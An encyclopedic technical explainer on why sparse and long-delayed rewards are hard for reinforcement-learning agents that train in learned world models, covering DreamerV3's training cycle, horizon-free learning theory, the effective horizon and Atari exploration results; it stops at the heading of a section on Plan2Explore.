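# Sparse and Long-Delayed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning from Imagined Experience

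## How an agent learns from imagined experience

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents learn only from what happens when they act. Others also learn a model of their environment, called a world model, and practise mostly on trajectories that the model generates. Researchers call this imagination. It requires no interaction with the environment itself, and agents that rely on it do well on many video games and simulated robot tasks. They still struggle when rewards are rare or arrive thousands of steps after the actions that earned them.

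Where sparse and delayed rewards cause trouble depends on the details of training, so this section examines one agent, DreamerV3, closely. It is a useful example because its designers ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues first described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published a revised account in *Nature*, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

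### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

The agent's aim is to make the return large, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

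$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. DreamerV3 uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead adds about 0.74 to the current return.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows its current policy. Since $R_t = r_t + \gamma R_{t+1}$, the value of a state equals the expected reward there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The agent can therefore estimate a state's value without waiting for the episode to end. It takes one step, then adds the reward it receives to $\gamma$ times its own estimate of the next state's value. Training on targets that include one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. DreamerV3 splits the work between two networks,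 an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

The idea of practising inside a learned model dates back to at least 1990. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, an architecture in which one learning process alternates between the real world and a learned model of it. On a navigation task, a simple Dyna system learned by trial and error while also learning a model and planning routes with the still-changing model.

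Models that could handle raw images came much later. PlaNet learned a model from images but had no trained actor. *Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020) explains that PlaNet instead searched through many predicted action sequences in every new situation. The first Dreamer kept PlaNet's model but replaced the search with an actor trained on imagined trajectories, so choosing an action in the real environment took one pass through a network. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) reports that Dreamer averaged a score of 823 over twenty simulated control tasks after five million environment steps, against 332 for PlaNet.

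The first Dreamer also added a critic to account for rewards beyond the end of an imagined trajectory. If an agent imagines fifteen steps ahead and only adds up the rewards within them, it can't distinguish an action that leads to a reward at step sixteen from one that never leads to a reward. Hafner and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as shortsighted. Imagining further only partly helps, because even a powerful world model predicts accurately for a limited distance. The first Dreamer therefore stops the trajectory early, and the critic estimates the remaining reward from the last imagined state. This also made the agent less sensitive to the exact length of the trajectory. DreamerV3 and its successor, Dreamer 4, use the same arrangement. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe Dreamer 4, which is also trained inside a world model, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

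### One training cycle of DreamerV3

The cycle starts in the real environment, where the actor samples an action from its current probabilities, with no lookahead. A replay buffer stores what the agent saw, what it did, what reward it got and whether the episode continued. By default, sixteen copies of the environment run in parallel. Hafner and colleagues list the buffer's capacity as five million in the settings table of their 2024 preprint revision.

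Each update draws a batch of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long, from the replay buffer. The newest experience goes in first, and uniform random draws fill the remaining places. Hafner and colleagues found that prioritised replay, which draws some experience more often than the rest, improved the agent, but they left it out for ease of implementation. At the replay ratio they chose for the video game Minecraft, the agent trains on each real step about 32 times, which works out to one update per 32 real steps.

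The first thing to learn from a batch is the world model. It has six parts:

- a sequence model, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which carries a memory $h$ forward from step to step, given the last action $a_{t-1}$;
- an encoder, $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, which condenses the current observation $x_t$ (an image, say) into a compact code $z_t$;
- a dynamics predictor, $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$, which guesses that code from memory alone, without the observation;
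- a reward predictor and a continue predictor, which estimate from $h_t$ and $z_t$ the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ (1 if the episode goes on, 0 if it ends);
- a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

The pair $s_t = \{h_t, z_t\}$ serves as the state for the actor and the critic. Three losses train the model, and the version in *Nature* weights them as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

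The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ adds up the errors in predicting the observation, the reward and the continue flag. The dynamics loss pushes the dynamics predictor's output towards the code that the encoder produced, while the representation loss, which has a small weight, pulls the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Reward is therefore only one of several signals that train the model. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in turn, they found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on reconstructing observations, which needs no reward.

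After updating the model, the agent imagines trajectories that start from states in the replayed sequences. At each step, the actor samples an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor predicts the next code, since there is now no observation to encode. The reward and continue predictors then predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Each trajectory stops after fifteen steps. (The papers write the horizon as $T = 16$, which counts the states, while the table of settings has $H = 15$, which counts the steps between them.) Because this process involves no images, a single graphics processor can run very many trajectories in parallel.

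The critic learns from the imagined trajectories by way of a target for each state, the λ-return:

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \Big( (1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1} \Big), \qquad R^{\lambda}_T = v(s_T)$$

In this formula:

- $r_t$ is the predicted reward at imagined step $t$;
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.997;
- $c_t$ is the predicted continue flag, so that nothing after a predicted end of the episode counts;
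- $v(s_{t+1})$ is the critic's own estimate for the next imagined state;
- $\lambda$, set to 0.95, decides how far the target leans on that estimate and how far on the rewards further along the trajectory;
- $T$ is the index of the last imagined state, where the critic's estimate has to serve for everything beyond.

This form is from the first version of the preprint by Hafner and colleagues. The *Nature* version has the value of the current state where the value of the next state belongs, which is presumably a mistake.

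The agent computes the targets backwards from the end of the trajectory. At $\lambda = 0$, each target would consist of one predicted reward and one critic estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, it would contain all the predicted rewards up to the end and a critic estimate for the final state. Intermediate settings take a weighted average of versions that use the critic's estimate after one step, after two, and so on. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the one-step version gets 5 per cent of the weight, the two-step version slightly less, and the full fifteen-step version the 49 per cent left over from all the shorter ones. Suppose an imagined trajectory has a reward of 1 at its fifteenth state and no other rewards. If the critic still outputs zero everywhere, the target for the first state is $(0.997 \times 0.95)^{14}$, or about 0.47. With an accurate critic it would be $0.997^{14}$, or about 0.96. The target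 therefore misses about half of the reward until the critic learns to predict it, even though the reward falls within the imagined trajectory.

The critic outputs a probability distribution over a set of possible returns, and its value estimate is the average of that distribution. The reward predictor works the same way. Hafner and colleagues report in the 2023 preprint that predicting a distribution instead of a single number sped up the critic's learning most where rewards were sparse. They suspect this is because returns there tend to cluster around two separate values, which a single number cannot represent.

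The critic trains on targets that contain its own output, so DreamerV3 steadies it by keeping it close to a slow-moving average of its past versions. The critic also trains, at 0.3 of the normal weight, on the real sequences in the batch with their real rewards. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments whose rewards are hard to predict, since the critic can then still learn from a reward that the reward predictor misses.

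The actor comes last. For each imagined action the agent compares the λ-return with the critic's estimate. If the return came out higher than the critic expected, the update makes that action more likely in that state, and if lower, less likely. In symbols, the actor minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \left[ \frac{R^{\lambda}_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big] \right]$$

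where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action and the fraction counts as a constant. The term $\mathrm{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. Its small weight $\eta = 3 \times 10^{-4}$ rewards the actor slightly for staying unpredictable, and this bonus supplies the exploration. $S$ measures the spread of recent returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Dividing by it keeps large returns in a standard range, but the floor of 1 means that small returns stay small. This is deliberate. When rewards are sparse, most differences between returns are noise in the networks, and scaling them up would drown out the entropy bonus and stall exploration.

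The improved actor goes back to the environment, new experience enters the buffer, and the cycle repeats. In practice acting and training run concurrently.

### Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and three horizons

Sparse and delayed rewards are separate properties, and a task can have either without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. For example, a keypad might have a thousand keys, only one of which gives a point, as soon as the agent presses it. An agent pressing keys at random needs about a thousand tries on average to find that key, but once it does, it is clear which action earned the point.

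A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. For example, an agent on a farm might pick one of two seeds at the first step, then collect a coin at every step whatever it does, and receive 50 coins at step 500 if it picked the good seed. Rewards are frequent, and any agent will happen to get the bonus within a few episodes, but it is hard to connect the bonus with a choice made 499 steps earlier.

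Many tasks of interest have rewards that are both sparse and long-delayed. One example is the Minecraft diamond task, which DreamerV3 was the first agent to complete from scratch without human data or a hand-built curriculum. In each episode, the agent gets one point the first time it obtains each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. All other steps give no reward, apart from tiny adjustments for losing and regaining health. The agent can therefore get at most twelve item rewards in an episode of up to 36,000 steps. Many of the items also require things the agent gathered or crafted much earlier.

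The same task shows why the word "horizon" needs care, since three different lengths go by it.

| Length | In steps | In game time | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | up to 36,000 | 30 minutes | the environment |
| Discount horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 333 | about 17 seconds | the discount factor |
| Imagination horizon, $H$ | 15 | three quarters of a second | the length of an imagined trajectory |

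Each trajectory DreamerV3 imagines covers three quarters of a second, so it would take 2,400 of them to span one full episode. The agent can still take later rewards into account, because the critic's estimate at the last imagined state is supposed to sum up what follows. Discounting shrinks those rewards gradually. A reward 333 steps away, at the discount horizon, still counts for 37 per cent of its face value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for 5 per cent. But experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond, and at that distance a reward of 1 shrinks to roughly $5 \times 10^{-32}$. The diamond's own reward therefore cannot guide DreamerV3's first moves in an episode, so rewards for nearer items have to guide them instead.

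The discount factor $\gamma$ and the imagination horizon $H$ are independent. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would extend the discount horizon to 1,000 steps but leave imagined trajectories at fifteen steps, and doubling $H$ would not change the discounting.

### Where a reward can get lost

A reward has to come through the whole training cycle before it changes the policy. It can drop out at any of these points:

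- The actor may never reach the reward, and then the replay buffer holds no trace of it.
- The buffer may hold it at a handful of steps among millions, which uniform sampling seldom draws.
- The reward predictor can achieve a low error by predicting zero nearly everywhere, including in the state that pays.
- Imagined trajectories may stop short of the reward or drift into states that the real environment would not produce. A continue flag wrongly predicted as 0 also wipes out everything after it.
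- The critic may not yet have passed the reward's value back to the state where the decisive choice lay, and discounting shrinks whatever does get there.
- By the time the reward comes, the model's memory may no longer contain the earlier event that explains it.
- The signal that finally reaches the actor may be so faint that the entropy bonus outweighs it.

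## Is a long horizon hard in itself?

Length alone cannot explain why the Minecraft diamond task is hard. Some long tasks are too hard for any learner, but under certain conditions a long task takes hardly more episodes to learn than a short one. Agents like DreamerV3 do not meet all of those conditions. Still, experiments with other deep agents, meaning agents built on large neural networks, suggest that in practice length matters less than how much an agent can learn from random play about which action to take next.

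### The worst case, and a lock with twenty steps

Suppose a task is deterministic, the agent chooses among $A$ actions at each of $T$ steps, and only one of the $A^T$ possible action sequences earns a reward. If nothing along the way indicates the right sequence, the agent can only try them one by one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learner there is a task like this in which it must try about half the sequences to have an even chance of finding the best policy.

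Suppose a lock has two buttons and takes 20 correct presses in a row to open. At each position, one button moves the lock to the next position and the other ends the attempt. The only reward comes when the lock opens. There are $2^{20}$ possible sequences, so an agent that presses at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts. Ruling out sequences that have failed helps little, since the agent still needs about 524,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Each extra press doubles these numbers.

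An agent that keeps track of the lock's position does far better. There are only 20 positions with two buttons each, so it has 40 pairs to test. The agent can walk to the furthest position it knows and press a button it has not yet tried there. Each test takes at most one attempt of 20 steps, so the whole search takes at most $S \times A \times T = 20 \times 2 \times 20 = 800$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. The R-MAX algorithm explores in a similar way, by treating every untried action as if it gave the highest possible reward. Laidlaw and colleagues give $S \times A \times T$ as its general bound in tasks without randomness.

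This is consistent with the worst case, because the lock has few states and the agent recognises each one when it returns to it. In the hardest tasks, which can be just as long, every sequence of presses leads to a different state, so $S$ is about as large as $A^T$ and systematic exploration does not help. An agent benefits from having few states only if it explores systematically. Until DreamerV3 first opens the lock, it explores only through the randomness from its entropy bonus, so it would need something like the million attempts unless its designers added an exploration method that rewards novelty.

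### A conjecture about long tasks

The lock is a single example, and it has no randomness. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether a long horizon is hard in general. They observed that people perceive long tasks as very challenging, yet the best guarantees for learning algorithms barely depended on task length. They suspected that a technical assumption was hiding the difficulty.

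The assumption concerned the size of rewards. If every step can pay up to 1, longer tasks have larger returns, so it is unfair to demand the same absolute accuracy in long and short tasks. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) shows this effect in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of tasks with states, actions and rewards. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return must grow as $SAT^2/\varepsilon^2$. But a return can then be as large as $T$, and measuring the error as a fraction of $T$ removes the factor $T^2$.

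Theorists therefore often assumed that each step gives a reward of at most $1/T$. This keeps the total at or below 1, but it also rules out any task that gives its whole reward in one step, as the lock does. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the total. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that this weaker assumption adds a factor of $T^2$ to the leading term of the older guarantees. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that some polynomial growth with $T$ was unavoidable, and the dispute over this conjecture was about sparse rewards in particular.

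Zanette and Brunskill gave a partial answer in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019). In their bound, task length $T$ appears only in terms that matter less as episodes accumulate. Ruosong Wang and colleagues then refuted the conjecture in 2020. As Li and colleagues explain, the proof relies on using episodes recorded under one policy to help evaluate others, so the number of episodes needed to evaluate a whole set of policies grows mainly with the logarithm of the set's size. The proof uses a finite set that contains a near-optimal policy for every environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The set's size is a power of $T$, so its logarithm grows only with $\log T$. The total number of episodes needed grows at most as $(\log T)^3$, and going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies this bound by eight.

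Later work removed even the logarithm. Li and colleagues did so first, but the number of episodes in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reduced this to a polynomial, with an algorithm that also runs in polynomial time. The newest paper, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a guarantee that, for high accuracy, matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, which are single-step tasks. The table lists the number of episodes each result requires for an error of $\varepsilon$, without logarithmic factors in the other quantities. The 2020 figure is as reported in *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhou and Gu, 2022).

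| Result | Episodes needed | Growth with task length $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ruosong Wang and colleagues, 2020 | $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^2$ | a power of $\log T$ |
| Li and colleagues | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Zhou and colleagues | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | none |
| Lower bound | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | none |

These results are stated in episodes, and an episode of 36,000 steps still takes 36,000 steps of experience. "Horizon-free" therefore means that a task twice as long takes about twice as much experience, whereas the conjecture implied that it would take more. The guarantees are also very loose for small problems. With the lock's 20 states and two actions, $S^8A^3$ comes to about 200 billion episodes, while trying sequences blindly takes half a million. The algorithm may do much better on the lock than its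 guarantee, which has to cover every environment of that size, including random ones. Still, the theorems settle a question of principle and give little idea of how long training will take.

### Why the length can drop out

Besides the cap on total reward, these results depend on the environment's rules staying the same from step to step. Each step is then another sample of the same rules, so longer episodes provide more data as well as requiring more decisions. If the rules can differ at every step, the learner has $T$ sets of rules to learn and sees each only once per episode.

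Theorists usually measure this difficulty by regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over $K$ episodes. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing rules make a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ in the regret unavoidable. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) covers this case for environments with a certain linear structure and allows rewards of up to 1 at every step. Its regret bound grows in the worst case as $T^{3/2}$, which is the best possible rate. A factor of $T$ comes from the unscaled rewards and the remaining $\sqrt{T}$ from the changing rules. Without randomness, the bound does not grow with $K$, apart from logarithmic factors, but it still contains a term in $T^4$.

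Most of these proofs concern small environments whose states fit in a table. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, come closer to learning in imagination, because their algorithm fits a model of the environment and plans inside it. The designer supplies a class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate models, which may be neither tables nor linear. In every episode the algorithm then does the following:

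1. It runs its current policy and adds each observed transition, from state $s$ and action $a$ to next state $s'$, to its data $\mathcal{D}$.
2. It keeps all models that explain the data almost as well as the best-fitting one:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{P}} = \Big\{ P \in \mathcal{P} : \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log P(s' \mid s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{\tilde P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - \beta \Big\}$$

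3. Among all policies and all the models it has kept, it looks for the pair with the highest predicted return, and plays that policy next.

The sum of logarithms is the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, and $\beta$ sets how much worse than the best model another model may fit before the agent discards it. Step 3 is optimistic planning. The agent collects the reward if the optimistic prediction is right; otherwise, the new data count as evidence against the model that produced the prediction, and the agent eventually discards that model. In the lock, the agent keeps a model in which an untried button opens the way to the reward until it has pressed that button.

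Up to logarithmic factors in $K$ and $T$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d \, \log|\mathcal{P}| \, \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_k} \; + \; d \, \log|\mathcal{P}|$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidate models and $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the variance of the return under the policy of episode $k$. The quantity $d$, called the eluder dimension, measures how often a model can fit everything so far and still be clearly wrong about the next state and action. $T$ appears only inside logarithms. If the environment has no randomness, the regret hardly grows with $K$ at all.

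A slightly wrong model does no more damage over 10,000 steps than over ten. The usual proof adds up the model's errors at every step, which introduces a factor of $T$. Wang and colleagues instead bound the damage from each error by how much the expected return can still change at that step. The variances of these changes add up to the variance of the return, which cannot exceed 1/4 if the return lies between 0 and 1. So only a few steps can change the expected return by a large amount, however long the episode is.

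Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Because the agent can't test optimistic guesses, the algorithm plans pessimistically, picking the policy whose worst predicted return across all plausible models is highest. With finitely many candidate models, the guarantee contains no $T$, even in a logarithm, but it does depend on how well the dataset covers the situations a good policy would lead to.

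### Where deep agents fall short of the conditions

DreamerV3 also fits a model and then improves a policy inside it, so it is tempting to apply the theorem to it. Some conditions cause no trouble. Dividing Minecraft's item rewards by twelve puts their total at 1, and the rules of the game do not change during an episode. Others fail:

- **Optimistic planning.** DreamerV3 has one world model and takes its predictions at face value. It keeps no set of plausible models, so it has no reason to go and check a promising possibility that its single model leaves out.
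- **Exact optimisation.** The algorithm needs the best pair out of all policies and all plausible models. Wang and colleagues concede that nobody can compute this efficiently in general. DreamerV3 makes small improvements to one policy, using short imagined trajectories.
- **A model class that contains the truth.** The proof requires one of the candidates to be exactly right. A neural network that compresses images into codes has no such guarantee, and even if some setting of its weights were exactly right, training might not find it.
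- **A known reward function.** Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows what every state and action pays, as do Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. In a small table this assumption costs little, since the learner can look up each entry once. An agent that has never seen a diamond has to learn the reward too.
- **The same objective.** The theorems concern the plain sum of rewards, whereas DreamerV3 discounts later ones.

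Researchers have removed the computational obstacle in special cases. Zhou and Gu give an efficient algorithm for environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of $d$ known models. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{K} + d^2$, which depends on $T$ only through logarithms. But an agent that learns from images does not start with a list of correct models to mix.

Without these conditions, the number of tries needed can rise steeply with the horizon, and how steeply depends on the training method. *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason in long chains, analyses a simplified task in which every step must be right and only the final outcome earns a reward. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. The training method makes actions more likely when the outcome beats the average, and the number of tries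 it needs per update grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Training on short chains first and gradually lengthening them avoids this, and does as well as rewarding every step. DreamerV3's actor learns by a similar rule, but its critic can in principle reward progress before the final outcome. The critic can do this only once it has learned something about the reward, and errors can accumulate as it passes value estimates back to earlier steps.

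A long horizon can also make a policy harder for a neural network to learn, and counting episodes does not capture this difficulty. A table can hold a separate action for every state and step, but a network has to fit one function to all of them. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that the best policy for a distant goal can be a very complicated function, so a network may fail to fit it even with perfect value estimates. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained by imitation became worse at reaching nearby goals when their training goals were further away. A flawless planner supplied the nearby goals in these experiments, so only the policy's own skill varied. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and some ways of mixing near and far goals kept performance high. *Horizon Generalization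 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some policies can improve over longer distances by mastering short ones, so the effect is not inevitable.

### The effective horizon

Deep agents break the conditions of the theorems and explore mostly at random, yet they solve many tasks in which the worst case would be hopeless. Laidlaw and colleagues set out to explain why. They start from a very simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which settles on one action at a time:

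1. From the current step, it lists every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions.
2. For each sequence it plays $m$ episodes. It repeats the actions it has already fixed, plays the $k$ actions and then acts randomly to the end.
3. It averages the returns, fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

There are $T$ rounds, $A^k$ sequences per round and $m$ episodes of $T$ steps for each sequence, so the total number of steps is

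$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Here $k$ is the number of steps the algorithm searches exhaustively, and $m$ is the number of random continuations it uses to tell good sequences from bad ones. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, whereas in the worst case it grows exponentially with the task length.

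In the 20-step lock, the effective horizon is about 20. Random play opens the lock once in $2^{19}$ attempts after a correct first press and never after a wrong one, so GORP needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to detect any difference between the buttons. If every correct press also earned a point, one attempt with each button would be enough, because the right button would earn at least one more point than the wrong one. The effective horizon would fall to 1, although the task would still take 20 steps.

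Next, suppose that the lock gives all these points at the end of the attempt instead. GORP compares only total rewards, which have not changed, so the effective horizon is still 1. By this measure, sparsity makes the lock hard, but delay does not. Delay can still cause trouble for an agent that bootstraps, because the agent has to pass value back through its critic instead of adding up rewards over whole episodes. It can also hurt when other rewards vary a lot, because GORP then needs more episodes to detect the difference in totals.

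### The BRIDGE experiments

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 tasks without randomness. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games), and 33 small grid worlds. The tasks last between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers used a program to enumerate every state of every task, up to tens of millions, which let them compute exact values.

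They first computed the expected return from taking each action and then playing randomly, and checked whether always picking the action with the highest value is optimal. They then trained PPO, a popular deep RL algorithm with no world model, for five million steps on each task.

| Is it optimal to pick the best action by random-play values? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
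| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

Random play thus points to the best action at every step in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 77 per cent of these and 29 per cent of the others. The association is strong but has many exceptions, partly because the table leaves out how many random episodes it would take to see which action is better. The effective horizon includes this number. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to predict the number of training steps for each task, then compared the predictions with the steps PPO took on the tasks it solved. The rank correlation was 0.81, against 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.26 for the $S \times A \times T$ bound. The correlation between PPO and DQN, another deep agent without a world model, was slightly lower, at 0.77.

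The predictions can differ widely, as in the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. With three actions, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Extra rewards for intermediate progress should help by lowering the effective horizon, as the points did in the lock. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 77 modified versions of the grid worlds. The predicted and actual changes in training time agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, based on looking a fixed number of steps ahead, predicted the changes for DQN better, with a correlation of 0.70.

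GORP memorises a fixed list of actions, which is useless if the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore developed a version called SQIRL. It plays randomly, trains a neural network to predict the resulting returns from the state and action, and improves these predictions with at most a few rounds of lookahead. They made the BRIDGE tasks random by adding a 25 per cent chance at each step that the environment repeats the previous action.

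PPO solved 96 of the 155 random tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that neither solved. The comparison somewhat favours SQIRL, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each task. Even so, SQIRL explores only by random play, and it could not have solved so many tasks unless random play was informative in them.

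Both studies have limits that matter for long-delayed rewards. BRIDGE stops at 200 steps because enumerating the states of longer tasks is impractical. For full-length Atari games there are only score comparisons, in which SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN in three of six games and lost to both in two. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. Neither study tested an agent that learns in imagination. Such an agent could run GORP's random continuations in a world model without using any environment steps. But the continuations would provide no information about the lock until the model had learned that opening it gives a reward.

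## Finding a reward the agent has never seen

As with the lock, practising in imagination cannot reveal a reward that is missing from the agent's experience. Designers have tried to get round this by giving the agent extra reward for novelty, making its model optimistic, and using human ideas of what is worth trying.

### Why imagination cannot supply the first reward

DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor on the replay buffer. If every reward in the buffer is zero, the predictor fits the data perfectly by outputting zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. It also outputs zero at the start of training, since Hafner and colleagues set the initial output weights of the reward predictor and the critic to zero. They did this because random initial weights could produce large imaginary rewards that delayed learning.

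With no predicted rewards, the critic learns that every state is worth zero. The λ-return then equals the critic's estimate at every imagined step, so the part of the actor's loss that compares the two vanishes. What remains is

$$-\eta \sum_t \mathrm{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]$$

and the only way to reduce this is to act more randomly. A million extra imagined trajectories make no difference, since all of them look equally good. The agent is left with random play, which in the worst case needs about $A^T$ attempts.

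The world model learned its dynamics from places the agent has been, so it has no basis for predicting what lies behind a door the agent has never opened.

After the agent finds one reward, the next may be just as hard to find, and by then the policy is less random. DreamerV3's actor always mixes in 1 per cent of uniformly random choice, so with two buttons each has a probability of at least 0.5 per cent. Suppose the actor has settled on a small reward nearby, and a larger one requires 20 consecutive presses that it now avoids. If each press has only this minimum probability, the chance of success is about $10^{-46}$ per attempt. Minecraft's item rewards help because they keep the next reward within reach at each stage.

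### A wrong model that the data never contradict

More data does not always expose a bad model, because the policy determines which data the agent collects. Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. The red one pays a coin half the time and the blue one pays a coin 80 per cent of the time. The agent tries the blue machine twice, wins nothing, concludes that it never pays and plays only the red machine from then on. Its estimate for red settles at the correct 50 per cent and its income matches its predictions, so it never discovers its error about blue.

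Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace it to a 1974 paper by Mandl, who studied agents that fit a model to their data and then act as if it were true. Mandl showed that the fitted model converges to the truth if any two candidate models differ in every state and for every action. Even the slot machines violate this condition, since two models can agree about red and differ only about blue. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without it, the model is only guaranteed to be right about the actions that the final policy takes:

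$$p_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

Here $p_\infty$ and $\pi_\infty$ are the model and the policy on which learning settles, and $p^*$ is the real environment. If $J(p, \pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $p$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the real environment, then

$$J(p_\infty, \pi_\infty) = J(p^*, \pi_\infty) \le J(p^*, \pi^*)$$

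The policy can be far from the best one possible in the environment, even when the model predicts its return correctly and no other policy does better in the model.

An agent tends to correct its overestimates by acting on them, as in optimistic planning. If it believed blue gave a reward 95 per cent of the time, it would play blue and find out the true rate. But an underestimate keeps the agent away from the data that would correct it. This asymmetry is the main argument for optimism. Mete and colleagues point out that DreamerV3 and similar agents face the same problem, since they too treat a fitted model as correct.

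### Three Atari games

Some Atari games are notorious for how rarely they give points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a maze of deadly rooms for keys and treasure. Pitfall hides its treasure in a jungle, and Private Eye sends a detective around a city. Hafner and colleagues report these scores after 200 million frames of training:

| Game | Random play | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Human reference | Human record |
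|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,368 | 0 | 1,852 | 4,753 | 1,219,200 |
| Pitfall | −229 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 | 114,000 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 73 | 100 | 26,432 | 69,571 | 101,800 |

MuZero uses a learned model to search through possible futures, while PPO has no model. Neither is weak in general. In Asterix, where points come often, MuZero scored 879,375 and DreamerV3 scored 441,763, compared with a human reference of 8,503.

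A learned model is not enough to find a reward the agent has never seen. PPO beat both model-based agents on Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero never scored a point. DreamerV3 did much better than the others on Private Eye but still reached only 38 per cent of the human reference. In Pitfall, random play loses points to hazards. All three agents learned to avoid nearly all of these losses, but a player can score zero by avoiding hazards without finding any reward.

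### Plan2Explore: seeking states on which models disagree

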